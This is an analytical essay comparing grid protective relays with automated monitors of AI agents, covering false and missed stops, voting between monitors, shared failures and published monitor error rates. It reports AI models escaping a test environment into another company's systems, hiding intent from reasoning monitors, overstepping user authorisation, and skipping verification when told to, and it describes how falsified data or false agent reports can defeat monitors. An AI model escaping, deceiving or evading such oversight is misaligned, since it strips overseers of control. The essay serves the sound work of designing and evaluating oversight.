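# When automated AI monitors cause the failures they guard against: evidence from power grid protection

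## Protective relays and AI agent monitors

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point on a power grid. When the readings indicate a fault, an abnormal condition such as a short circuit, the relay signals a switch to disconnect equipment. Engineers call this automatic disconnection a trip. Grid operators have used protective relays for about a century because a short circuit can wreck equipment and destabilize generators long before a person could react.

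Companies that run AI agents have begun to build monitors that are similar to protective relays. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending payments, with little human input. A monitor is an automated system that watches agents and can slow or stop them. Companies use monitors for much the same reason that grid operators use relays. Agents are too fast and too numerous for people to check every action.

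Protective relays sometimes disconnect healthy equipment, and losing that equipment can start a blackout or make one larger. Meyur (2022), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, cites North American data in which relay failures contributed to more than 70% of major disturbances. The relay failures did not necessarily cause those disturbances, and the figure leaves out the faults that relays cleared properly. Whether monitors for AI agents will have the same problem depends on how closely they resemble relays.

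### Hochstein's conjecture and prediction

Software engineers have met the problem too. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, proposed in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017) that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. Hochstein based this on incident reports and gave three examples from Amazon's cloud computing business. In a 2012 outage, the software that monitored the health of storage servers had a memory leak, a bug that makes a program use more and more memory. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service under a protocol presumably meant to provide fault tolerance. A 2017 outage involved a manual intervention by staff investigating why a billing system was slow.

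The three outages all happened at one company and were picked by the person making the conjecture, so they illustrate it but don't test it. We should also expect the pattern from arithmetic alone, even where every safeguard is worth having. Suppose a system would suffer 100 major failures a year without a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 99 of them but causes 2 of its own. The system now has three failures a year instead of 100, and two of the three involve the safeguard. The same caution applies to the 70% figure for relays. A high share of accidents involving protection is a good reason to examine closely how protection goes wrong, but it is not an argument for removing protection.

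Hochstein (2026) extended the idea to AI agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, published that August. The post responds to Boris Tane, who has started a company on the premise that agents should be the first responders when a software system breaks and should page a person only when they cannot handle the problem. Hochstein expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. Hochstein's concern is an incident too complex for the agents. They already have permission to act alone, so they try a repair, which makes matters worse. People join late and have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have changed since, possibly while the agents are still changing things.

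Hochstein and Tane disagree about whether an agent will hand over to a person in time. Hochstein doubts it will, based on Ashby's law, a principle of control theory that a controller must be more complex the more situations it has to handle. AI agents have that complexity, so they might manage the job, but it also makes their behaviour hard to foresee. As evidence, Hochstein cites a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills got out of their test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. The incident is decent evidence that agents can surprise the people who run them, but weaker evidence about agents doing repairs, which are not asked to hack anything. Hochstein also gives no date or probability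 for the prediction.

The prediction also concerns agents that repair things, which can do almost anything an engineer could. A monitor can take far fewer actions, and a relay can take only one. Having fewer actions limits the ways to cause harm but does not eliminate them. The servers in the 2015 outage caused harm simply by leaving service.

### How a relay clears a short circuit

Relay protection has three parts. Sensors scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. The relay applies a decision rule to these readings. If the readings satisfy the rule, the relay sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt currents many times larger than normal.

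In Meyur's notation, a relay measures a quantity *W* and has a set *R* of readings at which it should trip. Its output *u* is 1 (disconnect) if *W* is in *R* and 0 (stay connected) otherwise. A reading may have to meet several conditions to be in *R*. For instance, a directional overcurrent relay trips only if the current is too high and flowing in a particular direction.

The relay can use only its readings, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well *R* matches real faults. A distance relay, a common type on long transmission lines, divides voltage by current to get impedance, which is roughly the resistance that a circuit offers to alternating current. Suppose a line has an impedance of 40 ohms from end to end. In normal operation the relay reads 200,000 volts and 500 amperes, or 400 ohms, because the circuit includes the customers beyond the line. A short circuit halfway along the line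 cuts them out. The voltage at the relay drops to 100,000 volts, the current jumps to 5,000 amperes, and the impedance reading falls to 20 ohms. That is half the line's impedance, so the reading also gives the position of the fault.

An engineer would typically set this relay to trip immediately on any reading below 32 ohms, which is 80% of the line's impedance. Setting it to the full 40 ohms would risk a trip for a fault just past the far end of the line, because no measurement is exact. Heavy demand combined with low voltage also lowers the reading, even without a short circuit, and in bad enough conditions a relay working as designed can disconnect a line that has no fault.

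Each relay protects a part of the grid called its protection zone. Neighbouring zones overlap slightly so that no equipment is left unprotected between them.

The sequence is very fast. The times here are typical round figures for a high-voltage line on a 60 Hz grid, where one cycle of the alternating current lasts about 17 milliseconds. Older equipment can be much slower.

- **0 ms:** Lightning strikes, and current arcs across an insulator from the line to its tower.
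- **17 ms:** The relays at both ends have sampled enough of the disturbed current and voltage to compute an impedance of 20 ohms. They send their trip signals.
- **17 to 67 ms:** The breakers pull their contacts apart. Current continues to flow through an arc between the contacts until the alternating current passes through zero and the arc goes out.
- **67 ms:** The line is dead, and the rest of the grid carries on without it.

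If a breaker sticks, backup protection takes over, which is slower and acts only if the primary protection fails. The trip signal also starts a timer of perhaps 150 milliseconds. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the neighbouring breakers trip, which clears the fault about 220 milliseconds after it began but disconnects more equipment. Relays at more distant substations can detect the same fault, but they are set to wait around 400 milliseconds, so they rarely act. Engineers use the term coordination for setting reach and delay so that the nearest protection acts first and the rest does not trip.

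Protection misoperates when it acts without cause, too late, or not at all. Engineers therefore judge it by its dependability, the probability that it acts when it should, and its security, the probability that it doesn't act when it shouldn't. Security in this sense is unrelated to hacking.

### How a monitor handles a suspicious agent

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, defines real-time failure detection in terms that would almost fit a relay. The term means automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person.

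A monitor can stop an agent's session only if it reviews the session as it unfolds. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. That kind of review can still teach a company a lot about its agents.

A live monitor can read the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it opens, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the company runs the model itself, the monitor can also read the numerical activity inside the network. From mildest to most severe, the monitor can respond by alerting a person, throttling the agent (slowing it down or narrowing its permissions), pausing it so that it can resume later, or stopping the run.

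OpenAI has published accounts of a system that uses all three inputs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) covers monitoring in the company's internal research. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at hacking, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest.

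OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People become involved after layer 3.

A probe is a small detector that works on the model's internal activity. In its simplest form it computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of numbers inside the network at a given moment, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from examples of good and bad behaviour. If *s* passes a threshold, the case moves up to the next layer of monitoring. Like the relay's rule, this tests whether a reading falls in a set. Language models produce text in word fragments called tokens, and OpenAI runs its detectors on every one.

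The upper layers have no counterpart in a relay. The August account describes them together, as automated investigators of increasing sophistication and cost. They examine the agent's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A case begins when one number crosses a threshold, but by the end AI models are weighing evidence about what the agent was doing.

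If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. The Next Web reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording is less definite about how the run stops. It says the teams "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot conclusively determine in that time that the flag is a false positive. On this description, the software raises the alarm and people carry out the pause, which is the default when they are in doubt.

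OpenAI has a separate target, also of 30 minutes, for issuing an alert once monitoring finds something concerning. The two targets together allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, so the halt itself adds little time.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run a model rather than train it), though the figure varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for it and did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors, so the total overhead is unknown. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

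The limited computing budget helps to explain the layers. If a thorough review of an action takes as much computing as the action itself, reviewing everything would add 100%. A 20% budget would then cover at most one action in five, and fewer once the probes' computing is counted. If a full investigation takes fifty times as much computing as the action, the same budget covers at most one action in 250. A detector that uses little computing therefore has to look at everything and pass on very little, so anything the probes fail to flag may never reach the more careful layers.

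### Where the comparison holds

Protective relays and AI agent monitors follow the same sequence of measuring, applying a rule, and disconnecting. The table compares a relay on a transmission line with OpenAI's internal monitoring, as the company described it in 2026.

| | Relay | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | One protection zone | Research runs in which its most capable models use tools |
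| Reads | Current and voltage | Internal activity, written reasoning, tool actions |
| Rule | Fixed set of readings | Probe scores, then review by AI models |
| Disconnects | Breaker, on the relay's signal | Staff |
| Time allowed | About 67 milliseconds | 30 minutes from the highest-priority alert |

The last two rows show the largest gap. Thirty minutes is more than 20,000 times as long as the relay and breaker need. Involving people makes the system slow, but they can catch its mistakes before a pause, whereas no one can check a relay's decision before it acts. Grid experience with needless trips therefore applies most directly to monitors that halt agents by themselves, which Partnership on AI's definition explicitly includes. It applies to OpenAI's arrangement to the extent that staff under time pressure pause whatever the software flags.

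Relays and agent monitors also differ in how late they can act. A relay always acts after a fault has begun, which is acceptable because equipment can withstand the fault current for a few dozen milliseconds. An agent can do some kinds of harm in a single step. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. Only the check beforehand can stop a payment to a fraudster, however quickly the monitor works afterwards.

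An AI model may also change its behavior in response to a monitor, whereas lightning does not adjust its current to stay under a relay's threshold. The Next Web quotes earlier OpenAI research which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent, so that reasoning may be a poor guide to what the model is doing. Probes do not rely on the written text, but they still provide only indirect evidence, as impedance does for a relay.

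### An example fleet

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, for a total of one million. Ten of those actions, or one in 100,000, are harmful. If the agents work steadily around the clock, each one acts about every 86 seconds, and the fleet takes a harmful action every 2.4 hours on average. Any particular agent would cause harm about once in 100 days.

Having people review a day of the fleet's actions, at 10 seconds each, would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 people on eight-hour shifts, and almost all the actions they reviewed would be harmless. The company installs a monitor instead. The monitor can make a false stop, which means stopping an agent that was doing no harm, or a missed stop, which means failing to stop one that was. Because harmful actions are so rare, even a low error rate on harmless ones would produce many false stops. If the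 monitor's overhead matches OpenAI's 20%, it uses as much computing as another 200 agents.

Suppose the fleet follows OpenAI's 30-minute rule. An agent starts deleting files it should have left alone, and the monitor immediately sends a highest-priority alert. If staff use the whole half hour, the agent takes about 21 more actions before they pause it. If the alert also takes 30 minutes to arrive, the agent takes about 42. A monitor that could halt the agent by itself within a few seconds would usually do so before the next deletion.

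The same arithmetic shows how much work a monitor delays when it stops agents that were doing nothing wrong. Holding one agent for half an hour delays about 21 actions, which the company would hardly notice. Holding the whole fleet for half an hour delays nearly 21,000, of which on average only 0.2 would have been harmful.

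## Missed stops, false stops and the choice between them

For a relay, dependability is the conditional probability that it trips when there is a fault, and security is the conditional probability that it does not trip when there is none. Both measures can also be applied to a monitor. If *d* is the probability that the monitor stops a harmful action and *f* is the probability that it stops a harmless one, its dependability is *d*, its missed-stop rate is 1 − *d*, and its security in the relay sense is 1 − *f*.

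Neither dependability nor security is very informative alone, because a monitor can achieve perfect dependability by stopping everything and perfect security, in the relay sense, by never stopping anything.

### How one threshold trades the two errors

A probe tends to give harmful actions higher scores than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more of both.

For the example fleet, suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful actions follow a curve of the same width whose centre lies 4.37 standard deviations higher. The company can then choose among settings like these:

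| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 a day | False stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 9.8 | 10,000 |
| 3.09 | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 7.4 | 100 |

Cutting false stops from 10,000 to 1,000 costs 0.8 catches a day, and cutting them from 1,000 to 100 costs another 1.6. Moving the threshold can never improve both columns. Better evidence can, because it pulls the curves apart. (Real scores rarely follow bell curves this far into the tails, so a company would have to measure its own rates.)

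Pond, Lu and Mack, engineers at the utility National Grid and the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, say utilities have gone back and forth on this trade-off for as long as distribution systems have existed. After a relay fails to trip, the utility typically makes it more sensitive. Years may pass before the relay disconnects something it should have left connected, and the utility is then tempted to undo the change. Because both errors are rare, utilities give the latest one far more weight than it deserves.

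### Why grid engineers favoured dependability

A relay that fails to trip leaves a short circuit burning until slower backup protection acts, which can destroy equipment. A needless trip on a healthy grid usually does much less harm, because operators keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one major line. Engineers therefore often install two sets of relays and let either set trip the breaker.

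Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011), in *Line Protection*, estimated the effect of that arrangement using fault trees, which combine the failure rates of individual components into a rate for the whole scheme. They estimated that doubling the protection on a line cut the probability of failing to clear a fault in time from 2,562 to 168 in a million, while raising needless trips only from about 23 to 27 per thousand years of service.

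The choice looks harder when the grid is stressed. If demand is high and some lines are already out, the remaining lines may not be able to carry the current that a needless trip pushes onto them. Thorp and Wang (2001) argued in *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* that relay designs favour dependability (tripping when needed) at the expense of the security (not tripping needlessly) of the grid as a whole. Redundant relays protect individual equipment, but they also add devices that can trip wrongly and spread a disturbance.

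Phadke and Thorp had already proposed a remedy in *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996). Engineers would identify the lines and substations that pose the greatest hazard to the grid and add digital equipment to supervise the relays there. Phadke, Thorp and colleagues also proposed adaptive voting, in which the rule for tripping changes with the state of the grid. On a line with three relays, any one relay could trip the breaker in normal conditions, but it would take two of the three when the grid is under stress. The rule changes because a needless trip does more harm under stress, whereas a missed fault is serious in either state.

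### The base rate in the example fleet

At the middle setting in the table above, the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it therefore stops 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its stops (9 of 1,009) are justified.

So a monitor with 99.9% security in the relay sense is wrong more than 99% of the time when it stops an action, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. For half of its stops to be justified, its false-stop rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

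The average agent has one false stop a day. At half an hour each, the stops take up 500 agent-hours a day, or 2% of the fleet's working time, which the company could probably tolerate. The reviews would be harder to tolerate, because at five minutes per stop they would occupy about 11 people on eight-hour shifts, and fewer than one case in a hundred would be real.

A relay's base rate is even worse than this, because it takes readings many times a second and may go months without a fault. It still works because a short circuit is so distinctive, dropping the impedance from 400 ohms to 20 in the earlier example. Harmful actions by agents are often much less distinctive, since the same command to delete a folder can be what the user wanted or a disaster.

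### Voting between independent monitors

Requiring several monitors to agree is a way to get better evidence without building a better monitor. If each monitor flags an action with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the probability of a stop is:

- **either of two:** 1 − (1 − *p*)²
- **both of two:** *p*²
- **two of three:** 3*p*² − 2*p*³
- **any of three:** 1 − (1 − *p*)³

The two-of-three formula counts the three pairs that could agree, then corrects for counting a unanimous vote three times. Setting *p* to 0.9 gives the result for harmful actions, and 0.001 gives it for harmless ones.

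| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Missed a day | False stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 99% | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1.9 | 1 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.28 | 3 |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 0.01 | 3,000 |

Stopping when at least two of three monitors agree produces far fewer false stops and missed stops than using one monitor. Squaring a false-stop probability of 0.001 makes it a thousand times smaller, whereas squaring a catch probability of 0.9 hardly shrinks it, and the third monitor makes up for the catches that a strict pair would lose. If each monitor adds 20%, three of them use as much computing as 600 agents.

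Voting can be fast. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* describes a scheme that can disconnect generators at a large power plant to protect the grid. Three identical controllers read the inputs, vote and act within 17 milliseconds, but only if two of them agree. Voting within each trio guards against needless action, and the plant has a complete second trio to guard against failing to act.

Using fault trees, Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that requiring two of three protection schemes to agree before a trip would reduce needless trips from 27 to 0.9 per thousand years, if the schemes shared nothing.

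### When monitors err together

Nearly all of that improvement depends on assuming that the monitors' false alarms are independent. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that affects every monitor, such as an unusual but harmless command that looks like an attack. Each monitor still raises 1,000 false alarms a day, but all the monitors raise the same 100 of them. Both-of-two voting lets those 100 through, plus about one that coincides by chance. Two-of-three voting lets through about 102. Adding more monitors would not help, since even ten out of ten would all raise the shared 100.

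In general, if a fraction *β* of false alarms is shared, both-of-two voting wrongly stops a harmless action with probability

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Shared false alarms cause more false stops than coincidences do once *β* is larger than about *p*. Here *p* is one in a thousand, so if the monitors shared just 1% of their false alarms, the company would see 11 false stops a day instead of one. The more accurate the individual monitors are, the less overlap it takes for shared false alarms to cause most of the false stops.

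Shared misses also weaken voting rules meant to catch more harmful actions. If two monitors share a tenth of their misses, a rule that stops an action when either one flags it misses about 1.8% of harmful actions, instead of the 1% it would miss if their misses were independent.

Schweitzer and colleagues found the same sensitivity in relays. When they added common-mode failures (their term for common-cause failures) to the two-of-three scheme, needless trips rose from 0.9 to 2.0 per thousand years, and the probability of failing to clear a fault rose more than sevenfold. When two of the three schemes instead shared a battery supply, a communications channel and the transformers that supply their measurements, needless trips rose to 10 per thousand years. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated many of the inputs themselves, including the rates of common-mode failure, so these ratios indicate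 only the direction and rough size of the effect.

Some direct evidence on AI monitors comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected the agent's actions by hand. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

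The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Had the errors been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have raised detection from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than real developers, so their low overall score should be treated with some caution. But if a person and a model make overlapping mistakes, the mistakes of two monitors built on the same model probably overlap more.

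### Reviewers that read the same evidence

Monitors can also fail together because someone has corrupted the data they read. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local power network with 26 solar installations. An agent requests permission for some installations to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A gate, software that must approve the request before it takes effect, uses a physics model to predict the new voltage and refuses the request if that voltage would exceed the limit.

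The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the network's current state, which is based partly on data that the solar equipment reports through its vendors' cloud services. Xia simulated an attacker who falsifies these reports just enough to hide the danger while passing the standard statistical tests for bad data.

The gate approved 3% of unsafe requests when its data was accurate and 95% when an attacker falsified the data. The physics model was sound, but both it and the agent were relying on false information about the network. Asking the same equipment to report its voltage again barely helped, because the attacker repeated the false reading. A stricter limit with a 1% safety margin still let through 22% of unsafe requests, and it rejected every safe request in the test.

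Xia then built a gate that reads four smart meters outside the attacker's control, adds the predicted voltage rise to those readings, and tries out part of the request before allowing the rest. This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack. It also rejected 22% of safe requests on clean data, though Xia had deliberately placed all of those within 1% of the limit. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, which is a drawback for protection that needs to act quickly.

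Full independence was hard to achieve. The new gate still used the solar equipment's reported output to predict the voltage rise, and attackers who knew this got 87% of unsafe requests through. After Xia switched the prediction to the operator's own commanded settings, attacks tailored to the gate succeeded 20% of the time. Clerical errors also let unsafe requests through without an attacker. When the records assigned a solar unit to the wrong one of the network's three phases, they mislabelled the meters too, and the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests.

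The AI agents in Xia's study did better than the gate that shared their evidence. Xia let three Claude models read the meters without telling them to, and they did so in 89% to 100% of episodes. None approved an unsafe request in full under attack. But when the request came with a note stating that verification was not required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests in full and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one. An AI reviewer may check independent evidence when it is available, but it can sometimes skip the check when told that verification is not required.

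Xia tested one gate checking one agent, not a panel of AI reviewers, so the results give no value of *β* for the example fleet, but they do show how *β* can approach 1. If all three of the fleet's monitors read the same activity log and an agent can write false entries in it, a unanimous vote is no more reliable than one monitor's verdict. The company would do better to give the monitors different inputs. One could read the commands, another could read the model's internal activity, and a third could query the database or bank account that the agent is about to change.

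### Published error rates for agent monitors

The 90% and 0.1% in the example are invented. The most detailed published figures for a deployed monitor come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the action goes ahead if this second check clears it. The classifier doesn't check reading files or editing files inside the project.

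The table adds the tester experiment and a stress test by outside researchers, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises.

| Actions tested | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
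| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% | |
| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for agents that overstep while trying to help, but it is based on about nine misses and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

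The 81% comes from a much harder test. The researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user had authorised the work and how much damage it could do. Another Claude model judged that more than half of the resulting actions overstepped, and people then verified its labels. Some of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier, but even among the kinds of action it does check, the miss rate was 70%. Some of the labels are debatable, but a gap between 17% and 81% for the same product means that a monitor's dependability varies with its workload. A company cannot assume that the figure from a vendor's test holds for its own agents.

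Auto mode also gives a real example of the trade-off. By itself, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real overstepping ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the example fleet sent every action through this classifier, the reasoning stage would reduce false stops from 85,000 a day to 4,000 but let through about one more harmful action a day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false stop does compared with a missed harmful action.

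Later changes may have improved the classifier's evidence as well as moved its threshold. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-block rate with that result, so the improvement may have come partly from blocking more.

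### When one missed catastrophe outweighs the false stops

Someone responsible for a dangerous agent could object that counting missed and false stops is the wrong way to choose a rule, because a false stop wastes a few minutes while a missed stop could wipe out a company's data or worse. On this view, one catastrophe outweighs any number of false stops, so the company should always choose the most sensitive rule available.

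An expected-cost formula shows what the objection assumes. Let *H* and *N* be the numbers of harmful and harmless actions a day, *M* the average cost of a missed stop, and *S* the cost of a false stop. The monitor's errors then cost, each day,

*H*(1 − *d*)*M* + *N f S*

In the example fleet, assuming independent errors, any-of-three voting catches 0.27 more harmful actions a day than two-of-three voting and makes about 2,994 more false stops. It is worth using if 0.27*M* is greater than 2,994*S*, so a missed stop must cost more than about 11,000 times as much as a false one. If a false stop wastes $5 of work, a missed stop must cost more than about $55,000 on average. That figure is plausible for some agents but far too high for others.

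The objection is right whenever *S* is small and fixed, because a large enough *M* will always outweigh it. A company can also make *S* smaller. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to one retry. If a retry costs 5 cents, the break-even point falls to $550, and the company can justify a far more sensitive monitor.

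But the objection fails if a false stop can itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose a monitor halts an agent that is moving a customer database, after the agent has deleted the old copy and before it has finished writing the new one. Let *q* be the probability that a false stop does harm as bad as a missed one, and *s* the ordinary cost of the delay. Then *S* = *s* + *qM*, and the more sensitive rule is worth it only if

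(0.27 − 2,994*q*)*M* > 2,994*s*

If *q* is above about one in 11,000, the left side is negative and the argument fails for every value of *M*, because making the catastrophe worse makes both errors worse in the same proportion. A stressed grid is in this position, since a needless trip can help cause the blackout that the relay is meant to prevent.

False stops can also lower *d* if people have to act on them. In the tester experiment, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Suppose the fleet's staff have to confirm every stop and, tired from reviewing 3,000 false stops a day, approve a tenth of the harmful actions the monitors caught. Any-of-three voting would then stop only 90% of harmful actions, fewer than two-of-three voting would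 stop with careful staff.

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built this limit into a competition for AI agents that run a simulated grid. An agent lost 200 points if it let the grid black out without a useful warning. But each alarm used up part of the operator's attention. An agent could raise at most three alarms in a row, and then had to wait about 16 hours for enough attention to recover for another. An agent that raised an alarm whenever it was in doubt could therefore be unable to raise one before a blackout.

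The company can use different rules for different actions. A payment can usually wait a few minutes without harm and may be impossible to reverse, so any one of the three monitors should be able to hold it. Stopping an agent halfway through a database move can cause damage, as can disconnecting a line on a stressed grid, so two of the three monitors should have to agree. Anthropic already treats some actions differently. The classifier's rules never allow it to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

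Adaptive voting has a weakness with agents that it does not have on the grid, because an agent could reduce how often it is stopped by falsely reporting that it is in the middle of a delicate operation. The signal that relaxes the rule should therefore come from a source the agent cannot write to, such as the database's record of open transactions.

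## How often relays misoperate, and what is known about AI monitors

The example fleet's error rates are invented, but owners of the North American grid have to count and report their relays' errors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, collects the reports and works through six regional bodies.

US owners file reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, according to *Misoperation Information Data Analysis System*, a guide from MRO, the Midwestern regional body. NERC's *MIDAS Portal Training* (2021) asks them how many times their protection operated and how many times it misoperated. NERC encourages Canadian owners to take part but does not require it.

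Owners report misoperations for each "composite protection system", meaning all the protection on one piece of equipment taken together. If one of two relays fails and the other clears the fault on time, the owner has no misoperation to report. WECC, the regional body for western North America, therefore advises owners to check both sets of relays after every operation, including successful ones (*2024 Misoperations Report*, 2025).

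Owners sort misoperations into categories:

- **Unnecessary trip during a fault:** the relay disconnects healthy equipment because of a fault somewhere else.
- **Unnecessary trip without a fault:** the relay disconnects equipment when there is no fault at all.
- **Failure to trip:** the relay does nothing when it should act.
- **Slow trip:** the relay acts, but too late.

The wording of the first two comes from NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (2014), a draft standard. Under that draft, a trip that people cause while maintaining or testing equipment on site is not a misoperation.

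### The misoperation rate

NERC divides misoperations by all protection operations. In 2024 there were 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), which gives a rate of 5.6%. The rate in 2020 was 6.4%. The regions vary a good deal:

| Region, 2024 | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Texas RE) | 106 | 2,460 | 4.3% |
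| Southeast (SERC) | 250 | 5,703 | 4.4% |
| West (WECC) | 213 | 4,698 | 4.5% |
| Midwest (MRO) | 191 | 3,107 | 6.1% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 134 | 1,843 | 7.3% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 191 | 1,559 | 12.3% |

The regional bodies' own figures differ slightly, probably because owners can correct their reports later. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, puts MRO's rate for 2024 at nearly 6% and projects a similar rate for 2025.

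Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the misoperation rate in Texas rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025. In the West, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. The previous quarter's rate of 3.4% (41 of 1,208) was the lowest WECC had seen, but the difference of 12 misoperations between the two quarters could easily be chance.

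Most misoperations do little damage, but they are common in serious events. NERC analysed 60 transmission events in 2024 serious enough to meet its reporting criteria, and 34 of them (57%) involved a misoperation. If each of those 34 events involved just one misoperation, about 3% of the year's misoperations were part of a serious event.

### Why this is not a false-positive rate

A false-positive rate divides unnecessary trips by all the occasions when the relay should not have tripped. NERC's rate also counts failures to trip and slow trips in the numerator, and its denominator is very different because it leaves out all the time a relay spends correctly doing nothing. NERC's rate is closer to the share of stops that were wrong, which was more than 99% in the example fleet.

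Because the rate is misoperations divided by all operations, it changes with the weather. When lightning and falling branches cause more faults and relays clear them correctly, the rate falls even though no relay has improved. WECC attributed its record low to the high number of operations that quarter, and noted that other quarters had seen fewer misoperations. The rate across the continent also fell, from 6.3% in 2023 to 5.6% in 2024. Misoperations dropped by 3% while operations rose by 8%, so about 70% of the improvement came from the rise in operations.

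In the Northeast, by contrast, NPCC's operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559 in 2024. NERC thinks this was likely due to milder conditions, better control of vegetation or investment in equipment. Each of these is good for the grid but raises the misoperation rate, because it reduces the number of operations. Misoperations also rose, from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding and a change in one owner's reporting criteria. If operations had stayed at 1,752, the rate would have been 10.9% instead of 12.3%.

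Misoperation rates can also mislead when protection seldom operates. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) shows rates of about 12% to 30% on its 500 and 765 kilovolt lines, the highest voltages it covers. ReliabilityFirst is not very worried about these rates, because the lines have few misoperations and the rates are high largely because the protection operates so rarely. It would rather reduce the number of misoperations at 138 kilovolts, where the rate looks good but most of them happen.

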